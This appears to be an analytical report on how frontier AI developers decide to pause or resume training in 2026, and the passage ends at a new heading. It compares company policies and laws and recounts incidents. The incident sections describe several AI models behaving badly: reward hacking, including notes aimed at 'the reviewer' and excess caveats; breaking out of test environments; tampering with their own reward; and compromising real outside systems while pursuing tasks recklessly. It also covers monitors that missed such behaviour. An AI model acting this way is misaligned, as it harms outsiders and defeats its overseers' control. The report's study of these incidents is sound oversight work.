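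OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Of its two capability levels, High requires OpenAI to secure a model before deploying it, and Critical also requires safeguards during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the Critical level commits OpenAI to pausing development while it works out further safeguards.

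A company can add safeguards without stopping development. Whether it must also stop became a practical question in 2026, when OpenAI first gave a model the Critical label. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company paused some of its training that summer and let other work continue under stricter controls.

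OpenAI also decided that the Framework was no longer enough, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) it promised to "evolve" it to cover training as well as deployment. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that outside organisations were to take part. There is no confirmation that a revised Framework has appeared, but OpenAI has published guidelines alongside the old one. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and mentions a framework still in preparation.

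*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. A training run's team writes a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the run is safe enough. A colleague then writes a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, must trigger a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

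The August announcement had a similar rule. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Like a trial's boundary for harm, this rule doesn't require anyone to prove the danger before stopping. But the monitoring covers bad behaviour, such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, so an unexpectedly high score on a chemistry test wouldn't trigger it.

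Google released version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.0 defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a higher risk of severe harm. For each level, Google sets a lower alert threshold in its tests, so that staff have some warning before a model reaches the level itself. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google makes a response plan, which may include pausing development until adequate safeguards are ready.

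| | Anthropic (3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (Framework of April 2025 and guidelines of September 2026) | Google (3.0, September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | One of four thresholds, or a large rise in a model's risks | High or Critical capability, an unanswered alert, or a flaw in the safety case | A score at the alert threshold |
| When tests or reviews happen | Every 3–6 months for the Risk Report, with no timetable during a run | Before deployment, and before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Regularly, with no fixed interval |
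| Must training stop? | Only in two situations that depend on competitors | At Critical, on Fortune's reading, and after a veto or an unanswered alert | Not automatically |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What allows resumption | A strong safety argument, matching competitors' safety, or losing the lead | Adequate safeguards and an accepted safety case | Adequate safeguards |

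The policies are vaguest about the conditions for resuming. They require "adequate" safeguards, but the company's leaders decide what counts as adequate, whereas a trial's stopping boundary is a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance, and that the Framework was therefore not much of a commitment. Safety cases should make the reasoning easier to check, but they don't determine how strong an argument has to be.

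### An ability on nobody's list

None of the three policies has a threshold for the ability to identify the author of almost any anonymous text. Police could use a checkpoint with this ability to trace blackmailers, and a dictatorship could use it to find its critics.

The threats listed in Anthropic's policy are only a minimum, so the company can add others, and each Risk Report has to explain how the company chose which risks to assess. But the policy covers catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means the most severe, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The ability to identify authors might not qualify. The 30-day rule wouldn't apply, since it covers only sabotage and automated research. Staff could raise the ability at once, but the policy might not require an answer until the next Risk Report, and the run could be over by then.

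Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, for example, has no separate threshold for skill at cyberattacks, yet the company kept Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 largely because of that skill. The decision reflects well on Anthropic's judgement, but it is no evidence that the written policy works, because a less cautious company with the same policy could have released the model.

The Decoder describes OpenAI's Research Categories, which cover dangers that are poorly understood or lack good tests, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform. OpenAI fully tracks an area, with High and Critical levels, if the risk meets several criteria, including that it is plausible, severe and measurable. A newly discovered ability usually won't be measurable, because nobody has written a test for it. OpenAI would study the ability, but the Framework's duty to add safeguards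 wouldn't apply yet.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document explaining how the company meets its legal duties, directs staff to search more broadly for new risks, using internal research, outside experts and government advice. Its benchmark for severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A tool that exposed dissidents one at a time might never reach that threshold, however many it exposed.

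This document contains a more promising way to deal with surprises. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records why, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. Under the September guidelines, a problem that undermines the safety case also starts the process of pausing the run. Together, these rules could cover an ability that isn't on any list, provided the safety case assumed that the model lacked it. A team could meet that condition by stating in every safety case that no test result has exceeded its forecast. Without such a statement, someone would have to argue during the run that an unexpected ability, such as identifying authors, undermines a safety case that never mentioned it.

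Google has dealt with new risks by revising its Framework. Version 3.0, released 16 months after the first version, added a level for harmful manipulation. Revising the Framework is a sensible way to learn from an unexpected capability, but it takes far too long to help developers decide how to respond when one appears.

A policy can also fail on unlisted abilities because it bases its precautions on a forecast of what a model can do. The Next Web reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model undergoes reinforcement learning or evaluations that involve tools. The rule depends on a model's overall capability, so staff no longer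 have to foresee which skill will cause trouble, but it could still fail to cover a much weaker model with one exceptional skill.

### Whether the policies count an ability's value

Of the three companies' policies, Anthropic's most clearly requires weighing risks against benefits. In each Risk Report, the company must explain whether, and if so why, it believes the benefits to the world, not to its revenue, justify the risks. But the policy has no method for the comparison, and it applies more naturally to the company's models as a whole than to one ability at one checkpoint. It also doesn't specify in advance which benefits count, whereas the Women's Health Initiative's index specified its outcomes in advance.

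OpenAI's governance document bases its test for accepting risk on the scale and probability of harm and the strength of the safeguards, with no allowance for benefits. This has the advantage that nobody can excuse a dangerous model by pointing out how useful it is. But executives will still think about its usefulness when they apply the test.

OpenAI considers value when it decides who may use a model. It described its safeguards again on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that they include two programmes, Daybreak for cyber-defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, which reserve powerful abilities for vetted specialists. Restricting use preserves much of an ability's value while keeping it from most attackers. But it offers little guidance on whether to continue training, since further training could make the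 ability both more useful and more dangerous.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy used to be much stricter. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.0 loosened some of the testing rules but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

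Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately get a worse result than they could by cooperating. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one pauses and the others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence policy. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It had also found a fixed list of safeguards for future models too rigid.

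This argument is serious and has no real parallel in medicine. When a trial stops because the drug is killing people, its participants are no longer exposed to the drug, even if another company continues its own trial. When an AI developer pauses, it protects outsiders from its own model, but other developers' models could still harm them.

The fact that competitors would carry on justifies continuing only if the company's presence at the front also reduces the overall danger by more than its own models add. Anthropic may be right to believe this about itself, but every other developer can believe the same, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause. Outsiders have no good way to check whether the belief is correct.

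The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anyone who had joined or supported Anthropic because of the pause commitment had reason to feel misled. The timing strengthens this criticism. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It replaced the policy two weeks later.

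The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was about to break the old rule, or that it rewrote the policy to avoid a particular pause. A rewrite of that size presumably took longer than two weeks. Still, people make a commitment like this because they expect to be tempted to break it later, and it does little good if they can withdraw it as that time approaches. The board of the CAST heart trial also changed its rules, but it did so before seeing any results.

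Some conditions for delay remain, in an appendix on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
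| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

The last row is an inference from the other three, and it may well describe the usual situation. Anthropic and OpenAI both held the record on Epoch AI's index during 2026, so clear evidence of a safe lead would be hard to find. A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so an unexpected ability in biology or hacking would not commit Anthropic to any delay.

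Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy, in April 2026, that it can still choose to pause. In the current policy, it promises to "strongly consider" a pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Freedom to pause is much weaker than a duty to pause, because any company already has that freedom.

OpenAI made a milder allowance for competitors' actions in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change. Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to explicitly approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

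The collective action argument is convincing against an open-ended pause by one company, but much weaker against a short one. At the recent pace of Epoch's index, a developer that stopped completely for two weeks would fall behind by about half a point, well within the error of the forecasts. After six months it would be seven points behind, which might put the least careful company in the lead. Anthropic could have dropped the open-ended promise and kept an unconditional one to stop for two weeks after a serious surprise. Its argument for the rewrite doesn't explain why it kept neither promise.

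### What the law requires before release

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal rule about training. It puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission impose fines for breaches from August 2026.

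Signatories to the code agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks (large-scale risks to the public) acceptable. They also agree to run lighter tests at chosen points during a model's life and to include open-ended testing, partly to find unexpected behaviour and new abilities. The code therefore addresses both stopping and unexpected capabilities more directly than any company's policy does. Its main weakness is that each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk, although it must explain that standard to the Commission.

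OpenAI's governance document, its public summary of how it follows the code, is firmer about release than about training. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". The document doesn't specify what happens to training when the risk is too high. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and only in some cases to models in internal use, so a model still in its first training run may not be covered.

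California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they review catastrophic risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to stop training. Finding an unexpected ability in a test is not in itself an incident, so the developer may have nothing to report until the next summary.

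New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, shorter than California's, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) lists Illinois as the latest state to advance such legislation. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and the company wants a single national standard.

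The American laws resemble the companies' policies because the laws largely grew out of those policies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. GovAI likewise traces SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules partly to the companies' frameworks. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework, but the developer wrote that framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

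OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal compliance documents separate from their more ambitious policies. OpenAI designed its governance document to meet baseline legal requirements and uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the law did not require the company to keep that promise.

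## What developers did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted work several times in 2026 because of something a model had done or turned out to be able to do. They rolled back training, froze parts of it, restarted it under new conditions, and kept one finished model from general release. A written rule clearly required only one of these decisions, OpenAI's August hold on parts of its work on the Astra model. In the other cases, staff saw something worrying and decided at the time how to respond.

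Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own accounts, sometimes published months later. The companies are fairly candid about mistakes in these accounts, but they don't say how often staff saw a similar signal and continued the run.

### Three days of training undone

In February, while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats to its answers.

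Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how staff responded to this reward hacking. They returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned to do this, losing three days of training, and changed the environments (the practice tasks and their graders) so that the model would not learn it again. Changing the environments seems to have been the only condition for resuming. Anthropic cites no rule that required the rollback, and its capability thresholds don't cover this kind of cheating.

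An ordinary benchmark would probably not have revealed this problem, since a model that games its rewards can still score well. A person or a monitoring program had to read what the model was writing. Anthropic had been slower to catch reward hacking in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, detecting it only late in training. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff fixed numerous faulty environments before training Mythos Preview but missed others, so the model still trained on some faulty ones.

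### A day's review before wide internal use

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general abilities. To guard against damage to its own systems, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before opening an early version to wide internal use. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February, the day Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy took effect. Anthropic attributes the review to concern about this particular model and mentions no rule requiring it.

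A day is long enough to catch frequent misbehavior but not rare misbehavior. If a model does something reckless in one session out of 10,000 and reviewers examine 5,000 sessions, there is a 61% chance that they see nothing wrong. Once hundreds of people are using the model all day, a reckless session may occur within the week.

In later reports, Anthropic said that early internal versions of the model had taken a few actions it called problematic, and that it had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that the errors posed no significant risk with this model, but that the standard of rigour they reflected "would be insufficient for more capable future models". It rated the overall risk of the model causing serious harm on its own initiative as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

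The review was still worth a day's delay. A developer could learn more from such a review by opening internal access in steps, first to 20 people and then to 200, and checking the records at each step. Reviewers would then see many more sessions before the whole company depended on the model.

### A model for defenders only

Further tests of Mythos Preview unexpectedly showed that, without human help, the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. The early signs had pointed to general ability, not to this skill in particular. A model can probably acquire much of this skill just by becoming a very good programmer.

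On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. It instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limit its use to cybersecurity. The programme, called Project Glasswing, is meant to help defenders repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. Anthropic states in a footnote that its scaling policy did not require the restriction.

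In the announcement, Anthropic gave no end date and no test that Mythos Preview would have to pass before wider release. It planned instead to apply what it learned to safeguards for later models. By August, customers were using Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block prohibited hacking work. Selected partners had Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards. Anthropic had turned an exceptional decision about one model into a regular way of offering the same kind of ability to two groups of users.

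The benefit of a programme like Glasswing depends more on repairing flaws than on finding them. A known flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it, and a long list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. Volunteers maintain much widely used software and may not have time for hundreds of reports. The developer also decides which organisations get help first, and everyone else has to wait for the partners' repairs. Even with these drawbacks, limited access was better than general release in April, which would have given attackers the same tool on the first day and left defenders no head start.

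Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results that the company's researchers had obtained with the restricted model by July. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both.

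Having such a model also made Anthropic a more attractive target. In early April, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. No written rule seems to have required this either. Setting exit criteria for each team at the start is good practice for any hold, but Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview included no exit criteria this definite.

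### A month-long freeze on training environments

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed every environment, but a person had to judge each one it flagged, and the faults were accumulating. Staff also found that a fraction of training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers try hard to avoid this because it may teach the model to hide its real reasoning.

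In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it used for production training for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, and the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that ranged from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work. Flagged environments could return only after being fixed and passing a new review. The company doesn't attribute the freeze to any rule.

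That is a clear condition for resuming, and it applied to each environment separately, so a fault that was hard to fix in one didn't hold up the others. But it depended on careful review, and Anthropic later found that some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training. This is understandable, since someone who has cleared 20 false alarms in a row will probably check the next warning less carefully. Anthropic has been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

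Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to find out how they would affect it. A model had cheated in each environment during a real run, or reviewers had found that it was open to cheating. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do harm to get them. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

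The earlier version of the model served as a control group, which developers normally lack, so the experiment is good evidence that heavy exposure to such environments can cause dangerous behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the April freeze prevented any, because the experimental model trained on a high concentration of these environments. Faulty environments made up roughly a tenth of the normal mix, and some of those were merely broken. Anthropic only suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents.

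### Tests that reached real systems

In July, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents happened in an outside partner's test environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. All these Claude models ran without their usual cyber safeguards so that the tests would measure their full ability.

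Anthropic paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Internal evaluations resumed with stronger isolation and a monitor that can block an action, end the task and alert a person. Before resuming, outside testers had to agree to practices such as checking the isolation before every evaluation, telling the model what is off limits, and confirming that the task can be solved. By 31 August, most training had resumed with a similar monitor. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for a person to review them, and others for an improved monitor. Anthropic cites no rule that required any of these pauses.

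The company's public position was less clear during this period. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the sort of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause of several weeks, which had probably been under way on 19 August or had only just ended. Anthropic may have meant that it didn't need to stop as much as OpenAI had, but readers of its earlier statement were unlikely to realise that it had stopped anything.

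In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded instead that the models had been biased towards readings of the evidence that let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company regretted having inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts confirmed a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. METR is investigating all four.

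In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is lower but still concerning. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

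The conditions for resuming proved sounder than the first diagnosis, because isolation works whether a model is confused or reckless. Anthropic believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents. If it had resumed because it thought the models had merely been misled, it would have had to reconsider that decision a few weeks later.

The July incidents also weaken an advantage that AI developers seemed to have over trial committees, which is that they can stop training and keep testing the last checkpoint. Testing a model that is good at hacking can itself harm outsiders, so a hold may have to cover some of the tests that staff would need to lift it.

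### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident was broader. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided for each job whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra.

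During the pause, staff strengthened the isolation of the research systems, monitored more of the work, and raised the standard of behaviour required of models. Smaller-scale training then resumed under stricter controls. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. It cited no rule requiring the two-week pause, and the capability levels in its Preparedness Framework would not obviously have required it, because OpenAI was responding to something its models had done.

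The pause came too late to stop the hack, and on 26 August OpenAI reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A company that waits for an incident before it stops is in effect using the first harm to an outsider as its threshold for stopping.

### An ability OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI's hold on Astra was separate from the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra had no part, although the company's announcements describe the two together. Internal test results from the first days of August, along with expert assessments, prompted the hold because they indicated a large advance in programming and cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Framework's Critical level.

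OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, many jobs were still waiting, including the largest planned reinforcement learning run, and the company was moving safety research to the secure systems first. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. In April, Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview but had not announced a halt to its development.

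"Cannot rule out" was an appropriately low standard of proof for a hold. Staff looked for better evidence while the restrictions were in place. Astra had a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws, but some of the answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level.

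This is close to retesting an alarm with new tasks, except that OpenAI didn't wait for the second result before acting on the first.

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended. It resumed the largest run on 28 August because, it said, the new safety and security requirements for that run were in place. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

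OpenAI published some encouraging results at the same time:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task | 56% of tests | Never |
| Refused disallowed hacking requests designed to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |

These results are relevant to the restart but don't settle whether it was justified. They come from the version of Astra that OpenAI was preparing to release, whereas the held runs were for future versions, and further training can change a model's behaviour. The strength of a "never" result also depends on the number of attempts. A model that misbehaves in none of 100 tests could still misbehave about 3% of the time. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected the tests. OpenAI did not publish the standard the run had to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed comfortably or barely.

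Unlike the other decisions, this one followed from a written rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The rule left a lot to judgement, but it specified what kind of response a Critical finding called for, and staff announced that response within a day of reaching their conclusion.

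OpenAI has since released Astra models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported before the release that only trusted testers would get the strongest cyber abilities at first. Anthropic had restricted a whole model in April, whereas OpenAI restricted only these abilities and let the public use the rest. OpenAI's approach preserves more of the model's value, but it depends on safeguards that can distinguish attackers from defenders. OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

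### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts also resulted from the August pauses. Detectors inside the model check every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who must dismiss the alert within 30 minutes or pause the activity.

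The teams' 30 minutes to stop a model start only when they get the alert. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system first detecting the activity, so a model could continue for about an hour, a long time for software, before anyone has to stop it. Anthropic's new monitor can block an action before it happens, which is safer but will interrupt more harmless work. A developer could reasonably use both methods, automatically blocking the most dangerous actions and setting a deadline for responding to doubtful ones.

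OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The August announcement set no condition for restarting a paused activity, so staff who stop one have no standard for deciding when to resume it.

### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

The cryptography findings are the year's best example of an ability that is both valuable and dangerous. In the months before December, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had been there all along. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the US government that they were making much faster progress than expected. They hadn't broken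 encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to them. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government offices issued a warning. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the three offices described discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics chosen to resist future quantum computers. Eight large technology companies backed this call. Paoletto noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not identify the affected systems.

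Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, tightening security around their most capable models, and adding safeguards to keep the models from helping develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. The findings don't affect the official US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the papers on lattice cryptography, a branch of post-quantum cryptography, that Anthropic had published on 30 November.

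The joint statement doesn't mention a pause in research, but news reports do. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's pause began in October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. If the October date is right, Anthropic published its lattice papers during its pause. It may have finished that work earlier, or the pause may have covered only some kinds of research.

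By 7 December, the reported pause at Anthropic had lasted nearly two months, with no public condition for ending it. No company policy is known to have required the pause. The NSA was considering permanent rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and would let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

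Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend, because a method for breaking encryption would help attackers immediately, while defenders need years to replace their systems. The government could still tell defenders what to do without revealing the methods, and this is roughly what it tried. By contrast, when the board of the HERS hormone trial saw more blood clots than expected, it advised publishing the data at once, since patients could act on the news and nobody could use it to cause clots.

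But a vague warning also has drawbacks. Bitcoin depends on cryptography, and its price fell sharply after the announcement. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the US standards agency had issued one brief statement that named no algorithms, and that the experts who knew more were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. The public had to piece the story together from hints that might be wrong. People responsible for ordinary systems also can't easily decide what to replace first if they don't know which parts are weak.

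Pausing the research itself is harder to justify. The main argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist yet. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also thought that the government was right to decide how companies do this research and who sees it. But Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would carry on and that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". The joint statement endorses a similar argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

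One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that is also true of cryptography, a two-month pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. A short pause to secure the findings and warn the government seems reasonable, but an open-ended one could leave defenders knowing less than attackers. The companies and the NSA could avoid this by setting a date on which the pause ends unless they agree to renew it.

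### The cases side by side

| Case | Signal | Response | Duration | Condition for resuming | Required by a written rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview training, February | Reward hacking | Rollback | Three days of training lost | Repaired environments | None cited |
| Mythos Preview internal use, February | Signs of very strong general ability | Review before wide use | 24 hours | Passing the review | None cited |
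| Mythos Preview release, April | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Restricted use (Project Glasswing) | No end date | None announced | No |
| Anthropic's training environments, April | Faults arriving faster than staff could check them | Freeze on changes | About a month | Repair and a new review of each flagged environment | None cited |
| Anthropic's tests and training, after the July incidents | Unauthorised access to real systems | Pause of cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Brief for internal tests, several weeks for training | Better isolation and monitoring; agreed practices for outside testers | None cited |
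| OpenAI's training, after the July incident | Models compromised another company's systems | Pause of reinforcement learning on the latest models | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring | None cited |
| Astra, from 7 August | Critical cyber ability not ruled out | Hold on work below the new security standard | Varied by job | Meeting the new standard | **Yes**, the Preparedness Framework |
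| OpenAI's largest planned run | The July incident and Astra's test results | Hold | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, with no published pass mark | Arguably the same rule |
| Any OpenAI activity under the new monitoring | Top-priority alert not cleared in 30 minutes | Pause | Not fixed | None announced | **Yes**, the rule of August 2026 |
| Cryptography findings, autumn | Weaknesses in encryption now in use | Restricted findings; reported pause in research | Nearly two months at Anthropic by 7 December, reportedly | None announced | No known company rule; reported NSA request |

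## Conflicts of interest on monitoring committees

In most of the 2026 cases, the people who judged the evidence worked for the company training the model. Drug companies usually give that job to outsiders, but they choose and pay those outsiders. A monitoring committee can therefore have conflicts of interest too, and the FDA's 2024 draft guidance has rules to limit them. These rules deal better with members' shareholdings than with sponsors' behaviour, which ruined a large trial of a diet drug in 2015.

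### Four kinds of conflict

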